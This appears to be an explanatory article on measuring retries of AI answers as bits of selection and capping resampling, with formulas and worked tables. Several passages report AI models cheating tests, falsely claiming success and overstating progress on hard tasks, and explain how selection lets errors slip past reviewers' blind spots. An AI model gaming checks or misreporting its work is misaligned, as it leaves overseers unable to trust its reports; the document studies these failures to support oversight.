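# Counting retries as bits of selection: how to cap resampling of AI answers

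## Why the number of retries matters

People who use AI systems for serious work often reject an answer and ask again. Each rejection is a form of selection, because the answer they finally use is one that got past whoever was checking. Selection usually improves the result, but it also changes which mistakes remain. The amount of selection can be measured in bits, a unit from information theory, and a user could in principle use that count to decide when to stop asking.

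Suppose a company wants to release a new AI model and needs a written argument that the model is safe. It has an existing AI draft the argument. This AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, but it makes mistakes. A reviewer notices that the first draft cites a test nobody ran, and rejects it. The second draft overstates a result and the third gets a percentage wrong, so the reviewer rejects those too. Each time, the reviewer sends the same request again without comments. The reviewer finds nothing to object to in the ninth draft, and the company files it.

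That draft treats five experiments as five separate pieces of evidence, although all five depend on one assumption about how the model works. If that assumption is false, the argument has almost no support. The reviewer missed this because the reviewer also thinks of five experiments as five pieces of evidence. Some of the AI's drafts contain this error, and some contain others. This one got through, without anyone hiding it, because the reviewer threw out the drafts with the other errors.

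### The case in numbers

The *base policy* is the distribution of answers an AI gives to a question when nobody selects among them. An *attempt* is one answer drawn from that distribution, so the company's reviewer read nine attempts. The *check* is whatever accepts or rejects an answer. Here it is a person, but it could be a test suite or another AI. A *false pass* is a wrong answer that the check accepts, such as the ninth draft.

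The table gives invented figures for two questions the company might ask the AI. The reviewer accepts every sound draft and every draft whose flaw the reviewer cannot recognise.

| Kind of draft | Ordinary question: all drafts | Ordinary question: accepted drafts | Hard question: all drafts | Hard question: accepted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 67% | 2% | 17% |
| Flaw the reviewer recognises | 70% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
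| Flaw the reviewer cannot recognise | 10% | 33% | 10% | 83% |

The *acceptance rate*, s, is the chance that a draft passes the check. It is 30% on the ordinary question and 12% on the hard one. The *false-pass rate*, f, is the chance that a wrong draft passes. On the ordinary question, 10 of every 80 wrong drafts pass, so f is 12.5%.

On the ordinary question, review cuts the share of wrong drafts from four in five to one in three. Before review, one in eight of the wrong drafts has a flaw that the reviewer cannot recognise. All the wrong drafts that pass review have such a flaw, so a second reading by the same reviewer would not catch any of them.

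The hard question ends much worse, with five in six accepted drafts wrong, because the AI so seldom gets it right. The reviewer's false-pass rate is slightly lower on this question, at about 10%.

A user normally has no such table and does not know whether a question is ordinary or hard, but the number of attempts is a clue. On average, a draft passes after 3.3 attempts on the ordinary question and after 8.3 on the hard one. For any single question, a draft accepted at the ninth attempt is as likely to be sound as one accepted at the first, provided the attempts are independent. But eight rejections in a row make it more likely that the question is the hard one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming, where the check was a set of unit tests that run a program on sample inputs. The easy tasks passed within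 a few attempts, and false passes were more likely on the remaining tasks.

Such an error can also be innocent. In one of their false passes, the task was to write a program that returns only the positive numbers from a list. The model's program wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

Reviewers of research have blind spots of this sort too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested leading AI models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Planted errors may not resemble natural ones, and Litvak did not measure false alarms. Still, the result suggests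 that if an AI author rewrote a paper until such reviewers raised no objections, mistaken statements would mostly disappear and omissions would stay. More reviewers help as long as their blind spots differ. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that when AI judges share blind spots, adding judges can make them more likely to accept wrong answers.

Review by human experts also leaves room for selection. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing personas analysed the same four research questions and reached opposing conclusions. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each, without knowing that an AI had produced them. Two out of three reviewers found no major methodological error in 31 of the 40, and analyses from both sides passed. The reviewers were not necessarily wrong to pass them, because a sound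 method can still lead to a false conclusion. But a user who kept asking until the AI gave the conclusion they wanted could still expect the analysis to pass expert review.

### Measuring selection in bits

Some checks give a score instead of a yes or no. A user can then draw N answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is called *best-of-N*. The score is a *proxy score* because it stands in for true quality, which is difficult or impossible to observe directly. If an AI judge scores safety arguments out of ten and happens to give a point for a confident tone, the winner among twenty drafts will tend to sound confident, and it may have won because of that point.

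A *bit of selection* is one halving of the set of possible outcomes. If the AI is equally likely to produce any of 8 drafts and the user ends up with a particular one, that is 3 bits, because the set has halved from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* defines a general version of this measure, which expresses the improbability of getting an outcome at least this good without any optimisation as a number of halvings. A one-in-a-million outcome is about 20 bits. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that the measure doesn't include the number of trials. With blind retries the two are closely linked, since a one-in-eight outcome takes eight attempts on average.

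Real drafts are not equally likely, and selection often shifts the odds without settling on a single draft. *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) covers these cases. It is calculated by dividing each answer's probability after selection by its probability before, taking the base-2 logarithm, and averaging over the answers that selection produces. In the example of the eight drafts, the ratio is 1 divided by 1/8, or 8, which again gives 3 bits. If half of an AI's drafts are long and half are short, and a reviewer's mild preference for length makes three quarters of the accepted drafts long, the KL divergence is about 0.19 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms and give the answer in nats; 1 bit is about 0.693 nats.

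OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* (2022) uses KL divergence to measure how much someone has optimised for a proxy. When a user keeps the first answer that passes a check, the divergence depends only on the acceptance rate. With the figures in the table, it is about 1.7 bits for the ordinary question and 3.1 bits for the hard one.

So the hard question went through more selection and gave a worse draft. Bits measure how far selection has moved the answers from the base policy, but not in which direction. Three bits of selection for accuracy count the same as three bits of selection for a confident tone.

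### Approval as a pressure on errors

The company's safety argument resembles a plan that AI researchers take seriously. Under this plan, AI agents would do a growing share of alignment research (making AI systems behave as people intend), and each generation of agents would help establish that the next is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments. All four authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They focus on agents that are merely fallible, setting aside the possibility that the agents are scheming, meaning that they covertly pursue a hidden objective.

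Much of alignment research has no clear criteria for success, and human judgement is systematically flawed on some of it. One such task is deciding how much several related results prove together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all support a model's safety and all share an unnoticed assumption, the same fault as in the company's ninth draft. Developers train AI systems on human feedback, which rewards whatever human judges approve of. This pushes the system towards correct work when the judges are reliable, but otherwise it removes only the errors they notice. The errors left in AI research are therefore the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, and further training could make them even harder to spot. In most sciences later work would expose such mistakes, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the fault.

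An older essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, makes the same point with a software company. An executive rewards developers when fewer error messages appear on a dashboard. The developers fix some faults, but others now occur without an error message. Nobody has to intend the concealment, because the reward selects for it. The essay adds that this would happen with weak AI systems too, since the only requirement is that humans consistently overlook some things.

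Bowkis and colleagues offer mostly reasoning as evidence. They also cite measurements on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Those figures show that models misbehave on hard tasks, but not that errors collect in reviewers' blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues grant that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

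Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that when AI agents worked on long, difficult projects, an AI reviewer's rating could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress. This was partly because runs that cheated and overstated their work achieved less but looked better. The author did not think this was deliberate sabotage. The report reflects one researcher's experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The author expected the behaviour to fade on similar tasks but persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

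One reply to Bowkis and colleagues narrows the worry. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic wrote that work on known alignment failures, such as deception, is comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark judges it rather than a fallible human. This holds to the extent that the benchmark is accurate. A program that checks mathematical proofs has no false passes, as Stroebl and colleagues note, so a user can resample against it any number of times without harm. A benchmark for deception is objective in that it gives everyone the same score for the same answer, but the score is still a proxy, and wrong answers can score high.

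Bowkis and colleagues write mainly about training on human feedback, but the same reasoning applies to retries. Training changes the base policy, and retries then select from its outputs, so a user who resamples adds a second round of selection for approval. The user has no practical way to find out how much the first round contributed, but can count the retries by keeping a log.

Retries, the second round of selection, usually add less than training does. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of around 10 nats, or 14 bits, before true quality began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 attempts to reach the same divergence, and picking one of nine drafts adds at most 3.2 bits. OpenAI also cautioned that not all nats are equal, so it would be unsafe to combine the two amounts into a single total. Even 3 bits can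 have a large effect when sound answers are rare, as the table shows.

### From a count to a limit

A user who wanted to control this pressure could set a *bit budget*, the most selection to allow before using an answer, and use it to calculate a *retry cap*, K, the most attempts to allow on one question. A budget of 3 bits would give a cap of 8. The user would still need a reason to choose a budget of 3 bits rather than 6.

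Stroebl and colleagues found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten. That figure comes from testing 2024 models on short programming exercises, so it is only a rule of thumb for a safety argument. A better-founded cap would be based on how often the check fails and how much risk the user will accept. It would also have to work when nobody can observe the true quality of the answers, as was the case for the company's reviewer. The central question about retry limits is whether a count of attempts can support such a cap.

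The count misleads when the attempts aren't independent draws from one base policy, because the arithmetic assumes they are. The company's nine drafts met that condition only because the reviewer sent the same request each time and explained nothing. If the reviewer had listed objections, the AI could have written each new draft to meet them, and the nine attempts might have involved far more selection than nine independent draws. Near-identical drafts would have involved less. And if four colleagues had each sent the AI the same request and passed on only the draft they liked best, the reviewer's log would have shown four attempts, however many the colleagues had made.

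## Theory: how many bits a choice among N answers contains

Suppose the company's reviewer asks for ten drafts at once, each an independent attempt from the same base policy, and keeps the one that an AI judge scores highest. The simplest measure of this selection, the logarithm of the number of attempts, gives 3.3 bits. KL divergence gives 2.0 bits, and the measure Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* gives 4.2 bits on average. When N is large, the three measures differ by fixed amounts. With only ten drafts, those amounts are a large part of the total, so a bit budget means little unless the user says which measure it refers to.

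### The most that N attempts can change

Let p be the probability that a single attempt produces a particular answer. The user can end up with that answer only if at least one of the N attempts produces it, and the probability of that is at most N times p.

However the user chooses among N answers, whether by score, length or agreement with their own view, no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was before. The increase is therefore at most log₂ N bits, which is 1 bit for two attempts and 3.3 bits for ten. The limit also applies to groups of answers, such as all the drafts that share one flaw, which makes it useful for setting a bit budget.

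For independent attempts, the exact chance that the answer appears is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a thousand, the answer appears in ten attempts 0.996% of the time, just under the limit of 1%. The limit is far too high for a common answer, because an answer that the AI gives half the time can at most double in probability, however many attempts the user makes.

### The KL divergence of the best of N

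Choosing among N answers makes no answer more than N times as likely. The KL divergence is the average log of the ratio between an answer's probability after selection and before, so it cannot exceed log N. For best-of-N it is lower, and a short calculation with ranks gives the exact value.

Each answer has a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the base policy's answers that score below it. An answer with rank 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the base policy's answers. If scores never tie and no single answer has a noticeable probability, an answer sampled once from the base policy is equally likely to have any rank, so the probability density of u is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1.

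The best of N attempts has a rank below u only if all N attempts do, which happens with probability u^N. The derivative of u^N is the density of the winner's rank:

N·u^(N−1)

Because the density before selection was 1, this expression is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u. With ten attempts, an answer at the top becomes 10 times as likely, the largest increase any selection rule can produce. An answer at rank 0.9 becomes 3.9 times as likely, and one at rank 0.5 becomes about a fiftieth as likely as before.

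The KL divergence is the average of ln(N·u^(N−1)) over the winners. The logarithm splits into ln N plus (N−1) times ln u, and the average of ln u over the winners is −1/N. The result, in nats, is:

ln N − (N−1)/N

For ten attempts this is 2.303 − 0.9 = 1.403 nats, or 2.0 bits. The second term is subtracted because the winner usually falls somewhat short of the top rank, where the increase is largest. This term approaches 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, as N grows, so reaching 10 nats requires ln N to be about 11, which gives OpenAI's figure of 60,000 attempts.

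Picking the better of two drafts counts as only 0.28 bits of selection under this formula, much less than the 1 bit that log N gives. The selection is weak because both drafts come from the worse half of the AI's range a quarter of the time.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) connects the two measures through the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable parameter α. A higher α gives more weight to the answers whose probability rose most. Mroueh's upper bound for best-of-N equals the KL formula as α approaches 1 and rises to log N as α goes to infinity. For ten attempts and α = 2, the bound is 2.4 bits.

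### How rare an equally good answer is

Yudkowsky's measure, which expresses in bits how improbable an outcome at least as good is, can also be calculated from the ranks. If an answer has rank u, a fraction 1 − u of the base policy's answers are at least as good, so it counts for −log₂(1 − u) bits. A draft better than 99% of the AI's drafts counts for 6.6 bits, however many attempts it took.

The essay does not discuss best-of-N, but the average for best-of-N is easy to find. For an ordinary attempt, −ln(1 − u) has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Light bulb lifetimes, in years, have this distribution if bulbs last a year on average and an old bulb is no more likely to fail than a new one. A higher rank corresponds to a longer lifetime, so the best of N answers corresponds to the last of N bulbs to fail.

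With N bulbs burning, the first failure comes after 1/N of a year on average. The remaining N−1 bulbs are as good as new, so the next failure takes another 1/(N−1) of a year, and so on until the last bulb burns alone for an average of one year. Adding these waits gives the average lifetime of the last bulb:

H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

This sum is the N-th harmonic number. For ten attempts it is 2.93 nats, or 4.2 bits. Mroueh uses the same exponential variables to prove the KL formula.

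H_N is always larger than ln N. The gap is 1 nat at N = 1 and shrinks towards 0.577 nats, or 0.83 bits, as N grows.

Even a single attempt therefore counts for 1.44 bits on average, although nobody has selected anything. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a related objection, comparing the measure to a p-value, which also adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the one observed. In the commenter's example, we know in advance that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence that there was no optimiser, even though chance produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries. So a high figure on Yudkowsky's measure does not by itself show how much selection took place.

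The figure also varies from one run to the next. For the best of ten, it averages 4.2 bits, with a standard deviation of 1.8 bits. Log N and the KL divergence do not vary between runs, because they describe the procedure and not the particular answer it produced.

### Comparing the measures

The table gives all three in bits. The KL column uses the formula above, which assumes that answers do not repeat and scores do not tie.

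| Attempts (N) | log N | KL divergence of best-of-N | Yudkowsky's measure, average for best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 10.8 |

From ten attempts onwards, each tenfold increase adds a little over 3 bits in every column. For large N, the KL divergence is 1.44 bits below log N and Yudkowsky's measure is 0.83 bits above it.

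A constant difference in bits between two measures multiplies the number of attempts a budget allows by a constant. The cap of 8 attempts for a budget of 3 bits assumes log N. The KL formula would allow 20 attempts, and Yudkowsky's measure only 3, since four attempts average just over 3 bits by that measure. Log N is practical because a user can calculate it from a record of attempts alone, without the scores.

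The number of bits also keeps rising after the winner has almost stopped improving. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that the winner of N attempts outscores a fresh attempt with probability at most N/(N+1), counting a tie as half a win. Going from 10 attempts to 100 raises this limit from 91% to 99%, while the value given by the KL formula rises by 3.2 bits.

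### When the same answer comes up again

Beirami and colleagues proved that ln N − (N−1)/N is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-N, and that the true divergence can be far lower. Researchers, including those at OpenAI, had treated the formula as exact.

Their example is an AI with only two possible answers, which it gives equally often. The score always favours one of them. A user who draws N answers gets the worse one only if every attempt produces it, which has probability 1/2^N. As N grows, the probability of getting the better answer rises from one half towards one. It can at most double, so the KL divergence approaches 1 bit and never exceeds it.

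| Attempts (N) | True KL divergence in the coin example, bits | Usual formula, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 8.5 |

The formula fails here because its derivation assumes that every answer has its own rank. In the coin example, the better answer occupies all the ranks from 0.5 to 1. More attempts raise the winning rank from, say, 0.7 towards 0.99, and the formula treats this as further selection, although the user receives the same answer at both ranks.

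The formula is accurate when N² times the probability of the AI's most likely answer is much less than 1, because N attempts are then unlikely to include the same answer twice. The formula is too high by at most 2N(N−1) times the most likely answer's probability, in nats. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error for ten attempts is below 0.0002 nats. If the most likely answer has a probability of 1%, the limit on the error is 1.8 nats, which is too loose to be useful because the formula itself gives only 1.4 nats.

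A safety argument many pages long easily meets the condition, because the AI will almost never write exactly the same text twice. Short factual answers don't meet it, because the AI often repeats them. When Beirami and colleagues tested prompts on Google's Gemma 9B model, the formula's value for questions such as "What is the capital of France?" was already well above the true divergence at about 20 attempts.

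Long drafts can differ in wording and still reach the same conclusion. If the reviewer only cares whether the draft concludes that the model is safe, there are two outcomes, as with the coin. The KL divergence between the conclusions before and after selection is never larger than the divergence between the texts, and it can be much smaller. The formula therefore still gives an upper bound for the conclusions, but often a loose one.

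Tied scores have a similar effect. Suppose an AI judge gives whole-number scores out of ten, one draft in ten receives the top score, and the user breaks ties at random. Selection can at most restrict the user to the top-scoring tenth of drafts, so the KL divergence cannot exceed 3.3 bits, even after a thousand attempts. Mroueh's proof covers scores with ties. It relies on the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory that merging distinct outcomes cannot increase a KL divergence.

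The true divergence can also stay level over many attempts and then rise. Beirami and colleagues give an example with five possible answers, where the highest-scoring one has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four are about equally likely. After a few dozen attempts, the user almost always has the best of the four common answers, and the divergence stays at around 2 bits. It starts to climb again once there are enough attempts to have a real chance of including the rare answer. At well over 10,000 attempts, when the rare answer is almost certainly included, the divergence is about 13.3 bits. The usual formula rises smoothly throughout, without the plateau or the later climb.

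### Estimating the true figure

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that also uses the winning answer's probability under the base policy. A language model calculates this probability as it writes, but many chat services do not show it to users.

If N attempts would rarely include the winning answer, the estimate is close to the usual formula. If they would almost always include it, the estimate is close to log(1/p), where p is the answer's probability, and this is the most an answer of that probability can gain. Between these extremes, the estimate is a weighted average of one term for each case, and the second term's weight is the chance that N attempts would include the answer. In the coin example with ten attempts, the estimate is 0.991 bits and the true value is 0.989.

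A single estimate can be far off when it depends on whether a rare, high-scoring answer happened to appear, so the user should average over several repetitions of the whole procedure. The estimate never exceeds the value from the usual formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that its average never falls below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical cases agree with the conjecture.

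The error in the usual formula is safe for a user who only wants to stay within a limit, because capping the formula at 3 bits keeps the true divergence at 3 bits or less. The error matters more when comparing methods, since it makes best-of-N appear to move further from the base policy than it does.

### Choosing with some randomness

Choosing less strictly reduces the amount of selection without reducing the number of attempts. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a way to do this. The user draws N answers and scores them as before, then picks one at random, weighting each answer by e^(β × score). When β is 0, all the weights are equal and the result is an ordinary attempt. As β grows, the highest-scoring answer takes nearly all the weight and the method approaches best-of-N.

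The weights are meant to get a high score for a given number of bits. For any limit on the KL divergence, the distribution with the highest possible average score multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(β × score). Soft best-of-N approximates this distribution from a limited number of attempts. Ordinary best-of-N can fall short of it. In an example in the same paper with three possible answers, best-of-N came close to the optimum only at about 50 attempts. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, for scores without ties, best-of-N matches the optimum exactly only if the scores follow one particular exponential pattern.

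Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, proved a limit on the KL divergence of soft best-of-N when scores run from 0 to 1:

ln[N / (1 + (N−1)·e^(−β))]

It equals 0 when β is 0 and approaches ln N nats (log₂ N bits) as β grows. For ten attempts and β = 5 it is 3.2 bits, slightly below the limit of 3.3. At that β, an answer with the highest possible score has 148 times the weight of one with the lowest.

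The true divergence is much smaller than that. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) proved in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that soft best-of-N is never further from the base policy than the distribution it approaches as N grows. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 5, that distribution is 0.94 bits from the base policy. A user choosing this way from a thousand answers would therefore apply less than 1 bit of selection by the KL measure, compared with 8.5 bits for taking the highest-scoring answer.

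Phan and colleagues also give a tighter upper bound on the KL divergence, which a user can calculate from the weights. It is log N minus the average entropy of the random pick, where entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the pick is. Suppose a user draws eight drafts, and the weights make two of them equally likely and give the other six no chance. The pick has an entropy of 1 bit, so this set contributes 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Averaging over many sets of eight gives the bound. It is always less than 1 bit above the divergence that soft best-of-N approaches with unlimited attempts, and a numerical search suggests that the gap never exceeds about 0.2 bits.

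A person who chooses inconsistently among drafts also applies less selection than one who always picks their favourite. But we can't calculate the reduction without a list of the person's weights, so log N is the safer figure to record for human choices.

### Bits depend on the base policy

All these figures are relative to the base policy, so if the AI changes, the same final answer represents a different amount of selection.

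Suppose one in 50 drafts from an older model meets the company's standard, compared with one in five from a newer model. On Yudkowsky's measure, a draft that just meets the standard counts for 5.6 bits if it comes from the older model and 2.3 bits if it comes from the newer one, even if the wording is identical. The company would need an average of 50 attempts to get a draft that meets the standard from the older model and five from the newer one.

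An experiment by Phan and colleagues shows the same dependence for soft best-of-N. They used a base policy with eight possible answers and changed only which answers received high scores, keeping the range of scores, the number of attempts and β fixed. Selection produced a small KL divergence when the high scores went to answers that were already common, and a much larger one when they went to rare answers.

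*Measuring Optimization Power* illustrates this with problem-solving. A solution that seems obvious to a human might be very hard for a chimpanzee to find, so a human judging how improbable it is will give it few bits. The essay also mentions IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, whose programmers did their work once, while the program had to search for good moves again in every game. Similarly, a developer trains an AI model and a user selects among its answers, and only the selection adds to the user's count of bits.

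Rewording the request also changes the base policy. If the reviewer asks the AI to state which assumptions the five experiments share, drafts that expose the flaw may become common without any selection. For ten attempts, log N is 3.3 bits with either wording, but those bits are measured relative to different base policies.

A user can still count drafts from different models together if they fix the plan in advance. Suppose the reviewer draws five drafts from each of two models and keeps one of the ten. Each answer is then at most ten times as likely as it would be if the reviewer picked one of the two models at random and took a single draft from it. The limit of 3.3 bits therefore holds, with an even mixture of the two models as the base policy.

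## Theory: resampling until a check says yes

With best-of-N, the user sees every draft before choosing, and each extra draft increases the amount of selection. The company's reviewer instead reads one draft at a time and files the first that passes. If the attempts are independent, the number of drafts the reviewer rejects does not affect the amount of selection.

### Why the attempt number drops out

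Let p be the probability that one attempt produces a particular answer, one that the check would accept. For the user to accept this answer at attempt n, the first n − 1 attempts must all fail and attempt n must produce it. The probability of that is (1 − s)^(n−1) × p, where s is the acceptance rate. The probability that any answer passes for the first time at attempt n is (1 − s)^(n−1) × s. Dividing one by the other gives the answer's share of everything the user accepts at attempt n:

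p / s

The factor for the earlier failures cancels, so the accepted answer follows the base policy restricted to answers that pass. Each of those answers becomes 1/s times as likely, and all others become impossible. Since this ratio is the same for every accepted answer, the KL divergence is its logarithm, log₂(1/s) bits, whether the answer passed on attempt 1 or attempt 40.

The essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a developer with a long list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developer picks ideas at random and trains a new model with each until one passes the test. Out of every 100 models, 9 aligned ones and 9 misaligned ones would pass, so the model the developer keeps has a 50% chance of being aligned, however many failed first. According to the essay,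 training a model directly to pass the test would probably leave the chance at 10%, because training could change a misaligned model just enough to pass.

The formula log₂(1/s) assumes that the check always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Human reviewers are less consistent. A reviewer who accepted 30% of drafts at random would apply no selection, because the accepted drafts would be like the others. The formula would still give log₂(1/0.3), or about 1.7 bits. For a partly random check, the formula therefore gives an upper bound on the bits of selection.

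The user also has to estimate s. The first pass takes 1/s attempts on average, but the count from a single question is only a rough guide to s. When passes are rare, log₂ of the count underestimates log₂(1/s) by 0.83 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 bits. In an extreme case, only one attempt in 1,000 would pass but the first one does, so the log of the count is 0 bits while the KL divergence is about 10 bits. This is consistent with the earlier rule that N attempts contain at most log₂ N bits of selection, because that rule applies to the whole procedure, including the 999 times in 1,000 when a single attempt fails.

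### What a cap on attempts changes

A retry cap cannot improve the accepted answers to a given question. On the company's hard question, five in six accepted drafts are wrong whether the cap is 3 or 300. The cap only affects how often a question gets an accepted draft. With a cap of 3, the ordinary question gets one 66% of the time and the hard question 32% of the time. With a cap of 20, those figures rise to over 99% and 92%, so the hard question gets an accepted draft almost as often as the ordinary one.

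A question needs b bits if its acceptance rate is 2^(−b). The chance that at least one of K attempts passes is then at most K × 2^(−b). If a question needs 10 bits and the cap is 16 attempts, this upper bound is 16/1,024, or about 1.6%.

| Bits the question needs | Acceptance rate | Chance of an accepted answer within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 99% |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 64% |
| 7 | 1 in 128 | 12% |
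| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1.6% |

A cap of 16 corresponds to 4 bits. Questions that need far fewer bits almost always get an accepted answer. For questions that need well over 4 bits, each additional bit roughly halves the chance of getting one.

Accepted answers can be trustworthy even when a question needs many bits of selection. For example, a proof checker rejects nearly every attempt at a difficult theorem but never accepts an invalid proof. Capping retries on such a question would block correct answers without preventing any errors. Whether a cap helps therefore depends on how many of the rare passes are false.

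### How often the user gets a correct answer

Let a be the chance that a single attempt is both correct and accepted. The user accepts a correct answer at attempt n with probability (1 − s)^(n−1) × a. Adding this up from the first attempt to attempt K gives the chance of ending with a correct answer:

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^K)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves this as a special case of a formula for several AI models that share the attempts. The part in the large brackets is the chance that at least one answer passes within K attempts, and a/s is the chance that an accepted answer is correct. The formula also covers a user who draws all K answers at once and picks at random from those that pass, because this is equivalent to shuffling the answers and taking the first one that passes.

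On the company's ordinary question, a is 20% and s is 30%. The chance of ending with a sound draft is 20% with one attempt, 44% with three and 64% with nine. It cannot exceed a/s, which is 67%. On the hard question this ceiling is 17%, and with nine attempts the company would get a sound draft 11% of the time, a wrong draft 57% of the time and no draft 32% of the time.

When the cap on attempts is small, false passes lower the chance of success only slightly. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that, compared with a check that accepts the same correct answers and no wrong ones, they lower it by at most K × f, where K is the cap and f is the false-pass rate. If f is 2% and K is 3, the loss is at most 6 percentage points. With more attempts, the ceiling becomes the main limit on success.

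More attempts cannot raise the ceiling, but a more accurate AI or a better check can. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the rate at which it accepts correct answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In the example of the training ideas, the odds that a model is aligned start at 1 to 9. The test passes aligned models nine times as often as misaligned ones, so the odds after passing are even.

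A second test of the same quality, with independent errors, would raise the odds of alignment to 9 to 1, a 90% chance. The developer would need 11 attempts on average instead of 5.6, and the selection would rise from 2.5 to 3.5 bits. The extra bit improves the result because it comes from a second test; allowing twice as many attempts with the original test would leave the chance of alignment at 50%.

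Best-of-N has a different limit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also shows that as the number of attempts grows, the chance that the winner is correct approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. For a pass-or-fail check, the limit is the share of correct answers among all those that pass. Either share can be higher. For example, if an AI judge gives its very highest scores to confident-sounding nonsense, a user who accepts any draft above a pass mark may do better than one who keeps searching for the highest score.

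### When some questions are harder than others

A retry cap matters more when a user asks many questions without knowing which are hard. Suppose a user asks an AI 1,000 questions. Each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct on 500 of them and is always wrong on the other 500. The check accepts 90% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. The user retries each question until an answer passes or the attempts run out.

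| Retry cap (K) | Questions with a correct accepted answer | Questions with a wrong accepted answer | Questions with no accepted answer | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 15 | 760 | 94% |
| 3 | 412 | 39 | 549 | 91% |
| 10 | 488 | 102 | 410 | 83% |
| 50 | 489 | 329 | 182 | 60% |

By the tenth attempt, nearly all the questions the AI can answer have an accepted answer. Raising the cap from 10 to 50 adds one correct answer and 227 wrong ones. With no cap, every question would eventually get an accepted answer, and just over half of those answers would be wrong.

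The check is no worse at the fiftieth attempt than at the first. At any attempt, 98% of accepted answers are correct if the question is one the AI can answer, and none are correct if it isn't. The overall share of accepted answers that are correct falls at later attempts because the questions still open after many rejections are mostly ones the AI cannot answer.

The last column averages over all answers accepted within the cap, which hides how quickly accuracy falls on later attempts. An answer accepted at the first attempt has a 94% chance of being correct, compared with 86% at the third, 53% at the sixth, and 10% at the tenth. Someone who knew only that the cap was 10 would give every accepted answer an 83% chance of being correct.

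Stroebl and colleagues built a similar model with easy and hard programming tasks, using figures they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. Llama solved easy tasks 87% of the time and hard tasks 13% of the time, and the tests accepted a quarter of wrong programs. Before any attempt, a task has a 58% chance of being easy. One rejection lowers that chance to 17%, and a second lowers it to 3%. With these figures, a program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, but one accepted on the third attempt is more likely wrong than right.

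Real sets of questions can be this uneven. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that a model from the previous Llama version solved problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

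A comment on the essay about training ideas raises the same issue. The essay assumes that each idea has its own 10% chance of working, but alignment may turn out to be so easy that many ideas work, or so hard that almost none do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. One that passes on the tenth attempt has only a 21% chance, because nine failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work.

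### The number of attempts as evidence

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result in *Mining or Synthesis?*, a study of how developers collect correct solutions to mathematics problems for training AI models. They showed that the more attempts it takes to get a solution past the check, the more likely that solution is to be wrong. The proof assumes that nothing is known about a problem beforehand, so every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. It also assumes that the check accepts every correct solution and has the same false-pass rate on every problem.

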